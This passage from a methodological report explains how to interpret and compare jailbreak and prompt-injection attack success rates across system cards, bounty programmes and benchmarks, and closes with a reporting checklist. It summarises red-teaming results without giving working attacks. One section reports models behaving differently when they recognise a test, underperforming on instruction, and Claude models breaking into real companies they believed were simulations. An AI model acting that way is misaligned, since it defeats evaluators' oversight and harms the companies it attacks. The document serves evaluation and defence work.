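Li and colleagues caution against treating this as a one-to-one comparison. The automated attacks had to succeed with a single message, while people could hold a conversation, and about 92% of the successful human attacks took more than one turn. Up to three people worked on each request, for as long as 30 minutes per person. Some of the automated attacks could read the model's internal numbers, which the people could not, and human testing cost far more. The single-message tests missed serious weaknesses, but the result doesn't show whether people succeeded because of their ingenuity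 or because they had more turns.

Nasr and colleagues made a closer comparison, although their conditions were unequal too. They ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, then compared the results with those of their search program on 29 shared scenarios. In each scenario, at least one participant succeeded, while the program succeeded in 69% of them. But the human figure pools everyone who tried a scenario, often hundreds of people, while the program's figure comes from a single run. Three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two had lower success rates than the program.

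The competition also shows that an average result can differ greatly from the best one. Only 0.4% of submissions worked against GPT-5 Mini with one of the defences, so a developer could truthfully report an ASR of 0.4% for that scenario even though participants had beaten it.

Automated attackers have since improved. In *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI tested its trained attack model on a 2025 collection of prompt-injection scenarios. On average, the model's attacks succeeded substantially more often than the human attacks that came with the collection. The comparison may have favoured GPT-Red, because it wrote new attacks for the test while the human ones were already fixed. OpenAI also cautions that the result doesn't mean GPT-Red is better than people in general. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, announced an automated method that generates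 universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems. Evaluators can no longer assume that human testing is the stronger check, and a developer who wants a convincing result should use both human and automated testing.

Developers also train on what their automated attackers find. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a monthly review of research, reports that training GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red substantially reduced successful prompt injections. A low attack success rate for GPT-Red against GPT-5.6 is therefore weaker evidence than the same rate for an attacker not used in training. Preference models have the same weakness when developers use them for both training and evaluation.

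### What the test of Constitutional Classifiers measured

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that Anthropic built around Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One classifier checks what the user writes, and another checks the reply as the model produces it and can cut it off. Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples based on written rules about permitted and forbidden content. Unlike Constitutional AI, the classifiers leave the model unchanged.

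Anthropic invited 405 people to attack this system and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all harmful questions in a field. Participants tried to make the system answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. Nobody submitted a jailbreak that answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unrestricted model.

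The researchers then ran a random tenth of the programme's prompts on versions of the system with different parts switched on. They counted an attack as a success if the reply had at least half the detail of a typical reply from a helpful-only model.

| Version | ASR |
|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | about 16% |
| Model with harmlessness training | about 14% |
| Harmlessness training and input classifier | 2% |
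| Harmlessness training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

The choice of prompts explains much of why harmlessness training seems to do almost nothing here. About 84% of the attacks failed even on the helpful-only model, so those prompts can't show any benefit from harmlessness training. Sharma and colleagues suggest that participants often changed the meaning of a question to avoid the safeguards, so even the helpful-only model gave answers that didn't count as successful attacks.

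The participants were also attacking a system whose underlying model already had harmlessness training. They had little reason to keep using prompts that the model refused, so the sample probably overrepresents the prompts where that training is weakest.

A second test in the same paper avoids the first problem by keeping only prompts that had worked on a helpful-only model, so the ASR of such a model on this set is close to 100%. A later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with harmlessness training had an ASR of 86%, and improved classifiers reduced this to less than 5%. The training therefore stopped about 14% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The first test showed a similar relative reduction of 12.5%, from 16% to 14%, but the tests differed in subject, model and scoring, so the match could be a coincidence.

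Both tests used jailbreak attempts, so neither measures how well harmlessness training works against plain harmful requests. It seems to work far better against those, since the models that Golchin and Wetter tested rarely complied with AdvBench's unaltered requests. The fall from 16% to 14% suggests only that this model's training added little protection against people who were already trying to get round it.

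The 0.5% also needs careful reading, because it averages over prompts from everyone in the programme, including beginners and people whose attempts failed. The most successful participants did much better, answering more than six of the ten questions at the half-detail standard in nine of their 113 reports. Sharma and colleagues think many of those answers exploited the scoring and were less useful than their scores suggest.

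### The model and the system around it

A deployed system includes the model and the provider's safeguards around it, such as classifiers, monitoring and account bans. In Anthropic's component test, the classifiers accounted for nearly all of the fall in attack success rate from 16% to 0.5%. Tests of whether RLHF or Constitutional AI made a model safer should therefore be run with the outside filters switched off, while tests of whether the public is safer should cover the whole system.

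Testing a whole system can also expose errors in its deployment. One report to Anthropic's programme appeared to contain a universal jailbreak until the researchers traced the result to an error in how they had deployed the output classifier. Better training of the model or the classifier would not have fixed this error.

The test also covers how often the system refuses ordinary users. The system that participants attacked would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's public chatbot, so its resistance is weak evidence about a product that people would want to use. The improved classifiers in the same paper raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05% for a later version, measured on real traffic in December 2025.

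People who download an open-weight model can leave out the provider's filters and easily undo the model's training to refuse. Davies (2025), a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, estimates in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that such models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed systems. A developer who publishes a model's weights should not quote an attack success rate that depends on filters.

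Safeguards can also change while a product keeps its name. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and gave trusted organisations a version without the safeguards, called Claude Mythos. The US government restricted Fable 5 a few days later because of a cybersecurity jailbreak. Access returned worldwide on 1 July, after the problem had been addressed. An ASR for Fable 5 from early June may not apply to the system that people used in July, so a published figure needs a test date as well as a model name.

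### Hours and queries to the first success

When a system resists nearly every attack, its ASR is close to zero and hardly distinguishes it from other strong systems. The effort needed for a first success can still show a difference. That effort is also a more relevant measure for universal jailbreaks, because an attacker who has found one can use it on many requests with little extra effort.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the older system's safeguards against biological misuse, using a weakness that was already public. Breaking the newer system's safeguards took more than 7 hours, roughly 40 times the effort, and required a new jailbreak. Both attacks worked about equally well, so a test of the finished attacks would not have shown this improvement.

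The institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. Progress was also uneven. Davies gives a jailbreaking time of 5 hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content, so a long time for biological misuse doesn't show that a system is safe in general.

These times come from a few experts. The institute expects a novice to take far longer to develop a similar attack, but a novice may need only minutes if someone has published a jailbreak.

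An average time can mislead if it leaves out failures. In Li and colleagues' study, successful attacks took 13.9 minutes on average against RR and 17.3 minutes against LAT, which makes LAT look harder to break. But people failed much more often against RR. A fairer figure is

time per success = (time on successes + time on failures) / number of successes

If each failure took one full 30-minute session, attackers spent about 42 minutes per success against RR and about 27 against LAT, which reverses the order of the two defences. The 30 minutes is an assumption, because some failed requests had more than one session.

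Cunningham and colleagues avoid part of this problem by dividing the number of serious jailbreaks by the number of all queries, including failed ones. A jailbreak is serious if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. The 95% intervals in the table are based on their counts and assume that each discovery is independent.

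| System | Queries | Serious jailbreaks | Per million queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 10 to 32 |
| Classifier that reads replies with their requests | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1 to 32 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 3 to 21 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28 |

The rates fall from the first system to the last, but this is weaker evidence of improvement than it appears. If the production version were as easy to break as the first system, testers would still find at most one serious jailbreak in about 12% of tests this size. The questions and rewards also changed during the work. The production version is clearly cheaper, however.

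Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours in total on the production version and found one serious jailbreak, which took 30 hours to find. Developers should publish both figures, because the 30 hours covers only a successful attacker and the total includes the time of testers who found nothing.

A bounty programme can fail to turn up jailbreaks that a few specialists would find, even after half a million queries. No participant in the programme found a jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions on the two-stage version, but experts working outside it did find universal jailbreaks for that version, using automated tools and substantial effort.

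### Cost to the first success

FAR.AI reports the effort in dollars. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues tested four leading models with 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques, then with 500 combinations chosen by an experienced attacker. The table shows how many combinations passed FAR.AI's 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random | Universal jailbreaks, expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
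|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 | 385 of 500 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 | 231 of 500 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 | more than $14,000 |

The figures for the last two models are statistical limits because the researchers found no jailbreak whose cost they could calculate. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, up to about 0.3% of all such combinations could still work.

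The costs also depend on the attacker's skill. A random combination worked on Grok 4.5 about 6% of the time, compared with 77% for the expert's choices. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rates were about 2% and 46%. The dollar figures assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) warns that they are not market prices. They are more useful for comparing the four models than for predicting what a criminal would spend.

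Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, so a model that resisted every attack in their tests could still fail against a stronger attacker. The security vendor Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, says that the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI says that it fixed those attacks, so the institute and FAR.AI did not test identical systems. But the institute expected further testing to uncover similar methods.

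Updated safeguards need testing too. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. OpenAI then updated them, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version. The six-hour figure therefore applies to the earlier safeguards, and the article gives no figure for the released version.

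### When a model recognises a test

Even a strong attack may give a misleading result if the model behaves differently in tests than in real use. The UK AI Security Institute says existing research shows that models can sometimes tell the two apart. Models can also deliberately do badly in tests of dangerous abilities when instructed to. As of its 2025 report, the institute had not detected a model doing this unprompted during its tests.

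Suppose a model recognises a share r of test prompts, and attacks succeed at rate a₁ when it does and a₂ when it doesn't. The measured rate is

ASR = r × a₁ + (1 − r) × a₂

If the model recognises half the prompts as tests, and attacks succeed on 1% of those and 7% of the rest, the measured ASR is 4%. The ASR in real use would be 7% if the model never mistakes real use for a test. These numbers are invented, since the institute's report doesn't estimate the effect on an ASR.

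Recognising a test can raise the ASR as well as lower it, because a model that thinks nothing is at stake may be more willing to cause harm. *AI Safety at the Frontier* describes cyber evaluations in 2026 in which Claude models broke into real companies that they took for simulations. Evaluators can look for either effect by comparing results on obvious test prompts with results on prompts that closely resemble real use.

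## Comparing figures from different papers and developers

Readers usually see an attack success rate or preference score next to another one, such as a rival developer's or an earlier release's. Before comparing two figures, it helps to write each one as a full sentence that names its estimand, the quantity it is meant to estimate.

An attack success rate (ASR) might measure the chance that a GPT-4 judge finds at least one harmful reply when an attacker sends a HarmBench request ten times to the March version of the model with its outside filters off. A preference score might measure the chance that American crowdworkers, told to penalise evasive answers, prefer the new model's reply to the previous release's on prompts they wrote themselves.

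The next step is to compare the baseline, requests, attempts, safeguards and judge in the two sentences. Where they differ, the reader can sometimes recalculate a figure from the published data, for example if one developer gives rates at both one and ten attempts. Otherwise, the reader can work out how much the difference could affect the comparison. If it could change the conclusion, the reader has to narrow the claim until the difference no longer affects it, which may leave no comparative claim at all.

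Chouldechova and colleagues found that researchers usually cannot recalculate mismatched figures to make them comparable unless the original experiments were logged in great detail. They had to run new experiments for their own case study because the existing logs were not enough.

### A rate of 2% and a rate of 10%

Suppose the developer of system A reports an ASR of 2% at one attempt, and the developer of system B reports 10% at ten attempts. Both use the same requests, attack, safeguards and judge, so their tests differ only in the number of attempts.

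If every goal has a 2% chance of success against A on each attempt, A's rate at ten attempts is

1 − 0.98^10 = 18%

which is worse than B's. If instead 2% of the goals always succeed and the rest never do, A stays at 2%, which is much better than B's. The published figures fit both cases, so they cannot rank the systems.

These two cases are the extremes. When an attacker repeats the same attack and learns nothing between attempts, the rate at K attempts must satisfy

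ASR(1) ≤ ASR(K) ≤ 1 − (1 − ASR(1))^K

A's rate at ten attempts is therefore between 2% and 18%. If B's developer had reported 25% at ten attempts, the reader could have concluded that A resists attacks better at ten attempts, even without A's exact figure. This conclusion would not extend to adaptive attacks, because an attacker who learns from failures can exceed the 18% limit.

Patterns close to both extremes occur in practice. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) also covers the earlier Claude Opus 5. In a test of prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that an agent reads), Opus 5 had an ASR of 0.4% at one attempt and 3.6% at ten, close to the upper limit of 3.9%. In another test, Opus 5 operated a computer through its graphical interface, and the attacker had 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios. Five of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in the same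 scenario. If the scenarios had been equally difficult, five successes would have been spread across about four scenarios on average.

News articles also present mismatched figures together. In an article comparing how OpenAI and Anthropic test their models, VentureBeat gave ASRs of 6% on harmful text and 5% on malicious code for OpenAI's o1, and 70% in coding for Claude Sonnet 4.5. VentureBeat noted that the o1 figures were for a single attempt only. Producing harmful text and hijacking a coding agent are also different goals, so these figures can't be used to rank the two models.

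### Two Elo gains over different baselines

Preference scores have a similar problem with baselines. Suppose developer C reports that training raised its model 100 Elo points above a supervised fine-tuned model, and developer D reports a gain of 60 points over its previous release. Even if both used the same raters and prompts, the lead of C's model over D's is

100 − 60 + (C's baseline − D's baseline)

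If the baselines are equally good, C's model leads by 40 points. If raters prefer D's baseline to C's 60% of the time, D's baseline is 70 points stronger, and D's model leads by 30. D's model leads whenever its baseline wins more than about 56% of comparisons with C's. If that win rate is unknown, the figures show only that each model improved on its own baseline, and the larger gain may reflect a weaker baseline. Having the same raters compare the two finished models directly would show which one they prefer without using either baseline.

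### What recent system cards disclose

Most developers publish their safety figures in a system card or model card, a report released with the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) appeared two days after Anthropic's card. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) dates from February. The table summarises what each company discloses.

| Developer and model | Figures | Conditions and uncertainty |
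|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 | Harmless-response and over-refusal rates, and ASRs for prompt injection per attempt and per scenario | Results with and without particular safeguards, number of attempts, share of requests passed to an older model, some margins of error and exact counts |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Share of jailbreaks refused, success against repeated attacks, ASRs for prompt injection, and quality scores for health answers | Jailbreak tests without production safeguards, 95% intervals for a fixed set of jailbreaks, half of them from an attacker not used in training, and quality scores with and without a length adjustment |
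| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Summaries of evaluations, with full results in separate safety reports | A warning that the company may update the card as it revises the model |

Readers need both kinds of document to check a Google figure, since Google DeepMind puts the full results and its plans for reducing risks in the safety reports. They should also note the date of the version they used.

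Safeguards can change a figure far more than a new model does. Without a system prompt (the hidden instructions that a product gives its model), Fable 5.1 failed to give a harmless response to 5.33% of harmful requests (a 94.67% success rate). With the near-final system prompt for Anthropic's public chatbot, the failure rate was 0.47% (a 99.53% success rate), about one-eleventh as high. Claims about training should use the failure rate without the system prompt, and claims about the chatbot the rate with it. Fable 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 without the system prompt but better with it.

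Safeguards can also change the size of an improvement. OpenAI tested how often its models caused unwanted outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases, while working in office software. Without instructions about when to ask the user for approval, the rate fell from 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4% for Astra. With those instructions, which the models have by default, it fell from 8.0% to 3.0%. Both comparisons are fair, but the default one better describes what users gained.

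Scores for answer quality need the same care. HealthBench, one of the tests OpenAI reports, marks health answers against rubrics. Longer answers have more chances to meet a criterion, so OpenAI deducts points for length. Before the adjustment, GPT-5.5 scored 58.4 and Astra 56.9. After it, GPT-5.5 scored 56.5 and Astra 58.3. Someone who compared a raw score from one document with an adjusted score from another could therefore rank either model first. HealthBench points also can't be converted into a win rate or an Elo lead, because nobody chooses between pairs of answers. Anthropic says that crowdworkers help to improve its models by choosing between answers, so a win rate from the same workers would partly repeat the training signal.

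Exact counts used to be very rare. In a preliminary review of nine disclosures that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published between 2023 and May 2025, Kaur found only one endpoint (a single reported outcome) with an exact numerator and denominator for a harm rate. The Claude 2 result of 4 prompts in 328 fits that description. None of the nine disclosures gave the information about clustering needed to interpret such a rate.

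The review does not cover 2026, and Anthropic's September card is better in places. For example, it reports a test of agents that use a web browser, in which 29 of 1,100 attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded (2.64%), with ten attempts at each of 110 scenarios. The successes came from only ten scenarios, whereas 29 successes scattered at random would have fallen in about 26. This suggests that a few scenarios account for most of the risk and that the attempts are far from independent.

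### One benchmark in three system cards

Anthropic and OpenAI both report results from an Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark run by the security firm Gray Swan. Model developers, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute helped build it. Gray Swan took the attacks from public competitions, choosing ones that worked on several models.

In its July card for Opus 5, Anthropic used a version of the benchmark with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. By September, the benchmark had 37 scenarios and about 1,800 attacks. The table gives the estimated chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts.

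| Model | July version | September version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% | – |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | 9.2% |

Attack success rates rose for both Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests that the new attacks were harder to resist. Anthropic also changed the settings for the Claude models, having them tested without additional safeguards in July but with its standard blocking classifiers on in September.

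Ignoring the change of version would understate both companies' progress. Comparing Opus 5's July figure with Fable 5.1's September figure gives a 50% reduction, but using the September version for both models gives 79%. For OpenAI, mixing the versions gives a 58% reduction from Sol to Astra instead of 69%. OpenAI warns that scores in its earlier cards are generally not directly comparable with its latest ones, because policies, graders and datasets change. It is safer to take the old model's score from the new document, for which the developer has usually retested that model.

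A test can change even when its name and size stay the same. In July, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 refused 89.0% of 61 malicious coding requests, each sent ten times. In September, it reported 83.6% for the same model and the same number of requests, and attributed such differences to updates to the evaluation.

The September figures of 1.0% for Fable 5.1 and 8.5% for Astra are easier to compare than most. Gray Swan ran both tests, allowed 15 attempts in each, and drew the attacks from the same competitions. OpenAI counts 1,810 attacks and Anthropic 1,804, but a difference of six attacks is unlikely to explain a gap of 7.5 points. The safeguards are harder to compare, because Gray Swan tested Fable 5.1 without its special defences against prompt injection, while OpenAI describes its entry only as a "safeguards-enabled checkpoint".

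At most, the figures show that Fable 5.1 resisted this collection of known prompt injections considerably better than Astra did, with both systems as configured in September 2026. They don't show which company trained its model better, because both systems had safeguards active. They also don't show how either system would fare against an attacker who adapts to it.

OpenAI's own test shows a larger improvement from Sol to Astra than Gray Swan's benchmark does. Against attacks from GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, the share of indirect injections that failed rose from 96.23% for Sol to 99.79% for Astra. This means the ASR fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, an 18-fold reduction, compared with roughly a threefold reduction on Gray Swan's benchmark. The units differ, because OpenAI measures ASR per query and Gray Swan allows 15 attempts. But OpenAI also used GPT-Red to train Astra, so Gray Swan's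 benchmark is better evidence of how much Astra has improved against other people's attacks.

### Which model gave the answer

A product name may now cover more than one model. When a safety classifier blocks a request to Fable 5.1, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, can answer instead. The September card includes this fallback in its prompt-injection results for the first time.

The effect was large in tests with Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trained on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models. Shade made 200 attempts at each scenario. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded with extended reasoning on, as reported by Anthropic. The probes in the last column are an extra safeguard that looks for injected instructions.

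| Model | First Shade attacker | Stronger Shade attacker | Stronger attacker, probes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |

Opus 5 was the second most robust of the four models against the weaker attacker but the least robust against the stronger one. Sonnet 5 did best against both attackers without probes, but Fable 5.1 did best against the stronger attacker with probes on. Anyone claiming that one model is the safest would have to name the attacker and the safeguards.

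In the first test, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1. In the second, it answered about 64%, and every successful attack came from a request it answered. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. The 56.87% figure is therefore a fair measure of the system in that configuration but a poor measure of Fable 5.1's training. The lack of successful attacks on Fable 5.1 isn't a clean measure of its training either, because the classifier controlled which requests reached it and may have diverted the most dangerous ones.

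Fallbacks probably also explain why Opus 5's attack success rate against the first attacker rose from 0.56% in July to 2.68% in September. Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests sent to Opus 5 in the September test. Sonnet 5, which had no fallbacks, stayed at about 0.3%.

Fable 5.1's ASR in coding was 0.3% within 15 attempts on the shared benchmark, compared with 56.87% per attempt with the stronger version of Shade. Anthropic considers Shade's advantages unrealistic, because it trained on the test scenarios and real attackers seldom get 200 tries. This is a reasonable objection to using 57% as a forecast of real attacks, but it doesn't justify using 0.3% instead, because real attackers can also write attacks that are not in the benchmark.

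### Shared tests as a remedy

When one organisation sends the same attacks to every model, allows the same number of attempts and uses the same judge, most of the mismatches disappear. Developers also cannot pick the list of attacks on which they do best. Hardly any claim about the relative robustness of Fable 5.1 and Astra would have been possible without Gray Swan's benchmark.

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tried another approach. Each company ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, with some external safeguards relaxed. Testing models in ways their developers had not designed is a good way to find blind spots. The exercise was less suited to ranking the models, because the companies used different tests and each knew better how to prompt and configure its own models. Anthropic said at the time that they were not aiming for an exact comparison. The results are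 better evidence that particular problems exist than of how often they occur.

The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark is closer to a true standard, because it uses the same requests, types of attack and rules for judging replies for every model. But its attacks are all single messages, so two models with equal scores could differ widely in how well they resist a person who keeps trying over several messages.

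Testing by government institutes and other outside groups reduces the conflict of interest in a company evaluating its own models. Kaur argues that better methods cannot remove that conflict and that independent bodies should also hold private test sets. Kaur finds that existing efforts, including those of the UK AI Security Institute and the testing organisation METR, do more to check whether models also resist new attacks than to ensure large enough samples or a realistic mix of requests.

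Outside testers also depend on the access they get. For security reasons, Anthropic now requires external evaluations to run with its blocking classifiers on. This suits tests of the product but makes it harder for outsiders to check what training alone achieved. Outside testers can also make mistakes. Gray Swan found that some of its earlier Claude tests labelled "without thinking" had run with extended reasoning because the default setting had changed. Anthropic's September card corrects the figures.

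The main objection to standardisation is that the same test can still favour one system. A shared judge may make more mistakes on one system's replies than on another's, so evaluators still need to check the judge separately on each system. Such errors should be rarer where a program can check directly whether an agent carried out the injected instruction, as in Anthropic's browser test.

The origin of the attacks can have a similar effect. Models that contestants attacked directly tend to do worse on the resulting benchmark, because many of the attacks were tailored to them. For this reason, Anthropic in July marked Gemini 3.1 Pro's result as not directly comparable, and its September card leaves out models that were attacked in the competitions. OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks is biased against older models in the same way, since its writers were trying to break earlier GPT models. OpenAI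 says it expected the lower scores of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on this set.

Standard tests also become less useful as models approach the maximum score. Anthropic stopped reporting an earlier Gray Swan benchmark because its models had been at or near the maximum for several releases, and OpenAI dropped two of its prompt-injection tests for the same reason. Replacement tests can distinguish between models again, but their results can't be compared directly with older ones. Developers can still make some comparisons by running a few old models on each new version, as both companies did with Gray Swan's benchmark.

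On balance, a shared test is worth having because its remaining faults are easier to find and measure than the differences between two private tests. But it should include a check of the judge's accuracy on each system and at least one attack that adapts to the model. Otherwise, a shared score mainly measures how models respond to existing attacks.

### Different kinds of harm

A model with an ASR of 5% for biological weapons and 20% for hate speech is not necessarily four times as safe on weapons. The two sets of requests may differ in difficulty, and the criteria for a successful attack almost certainly differ. The harms also differ in severity, since one usable answer about weapons could do more damage than many insults.

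In Anthropic's tests of long conversations without a system prompt, the model behaved appropriately throughout in 60% of conversations about suicide and self-harm, 84% of those about child safety and 90% of those about elections. Anthropic warns against comparing these scores because it grades each area by its own rubric. The low figure for suicide and self-harm may reflect a demanding rubric, difficult conversations, worse behaviour or some combination. In its new test of influence operations, Anthropic counts partial help as harmful. A category graded this way will tend to show more failures than one where only a complete answer counts.

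Strict grading can affect scores even within a single test. Fable 5.1 scored lower than Opus 5 on single harmful requests, mostly because of its answers to questions about illegal drugs. In one case, it refused to name an injection dose but described how to make an injection safer. Anthropic's graders flagged many such answers for their procedural detail even when the answers discouraged drug use, though a public-health worker might have passed them.

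People also dispute what counts as harm in some areas, such as stereotyping and hate speech. Chouldechova and colleagues point to work on these "dissentive risks". A judge's errors are hard to measure in these areas because experts may disagree about the right answer.

Identical figures can also mislead, because they may measure different things. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, so the other 8.5% got something other than a refusal, whether or not the reply was useful. Astra's attack success rate on Gray Swan's benchmark also happens to be 8.5%, but that figure is the chance that hidden instructions hijack an agent within 15 attempts.

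An overall ASR depends on how many requests come from each category:

overall ASR = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …

where each w is a category's share of the requests and each a is its ASR. If a model's ASR is 1% for fraud and 20% for insults, a list with nine fraud requests for every insult gives 2.9%, and an even mix gives 10.5%. Two developers with identical models could publish either figure. Comparing the models one category at a time avoids this problem, provided that both developers used the same requests and rubric.

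### A minimum reporting list

Some details that readers need, such as working attacks or questions about weapons, are dangerous to publish. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes giving them to a confidential panel instead. In its hypothetical example, a developer tests a model on 2,400 prompts and claims that constitutional training keeps it below a threshold for help with weapons. The panel receives every prompt and its score, the judge's instructions, the reasons for the threshold and access to the exact model.

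The imagined panel finds that the judge disagreed with the majority of human reviewers on about 8% of a 200-prompt sample, and that the developer mentioned this but left it out of the threshold calculation. At that rate, about 192 of the 2,400 verdicts would be in doubt. If the developer's claim depended on a 2% failure rate, or 48 prompts, the disputed verdicts would outnumber the failures four to one. The panel also notes that the developer did not test the model as an agent or check whether it recognised that it was being tested. Publishing such caveats would reveal nothing dangerous.

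Kaur's template for reporting a test in which no attack succeeded has 22 fields, most of which developers could fill in from data they already have. A shorter list, which also covers preference scores, would be enough for most comparisons:

1. **Claim:** one sentence that names the estimand and says whether the claim is about training, the model or the whole product.
2. **System:** the exact version, test date, system prompt, reasoning setting and active safeguards, with the share of requests that another model answered.
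3. **Baseline:** its identity and its score under the same conditions, with the figures before and after the change.
4. **Prompts:** their number, source and mix of categories, and any overlap with training data.
5. **Attacker:** its knowledge and access, whether it adapts, and its ASR at several numbers of attempts, beside the rate for repeating the unaltered request.
6. **Check on the attack:** how often the same attack succeeds on a model known to be unsafe.
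7. **Judge:** the rule for success, the error rates for each system and attack, and the number of human labels behind them.
8. **Raters, for a preference score:** who they were, their instructions, the treatment of ties, and the results with and without a correction for length.
9. **Counts:** an exact numerator and denominator in the same unit, the number of replies per prompt, and an interval that allows for related prompts.
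10. **Over-refusal:** the rate on harmless requests with the same settings and safeguards.
11. **Categories:** separate results for each kind of harm, and the weights behind any overall figure.
12. **Item-level data:** the result for every prompt, published where it is safe to do so and otherwise open to an independent auditor.
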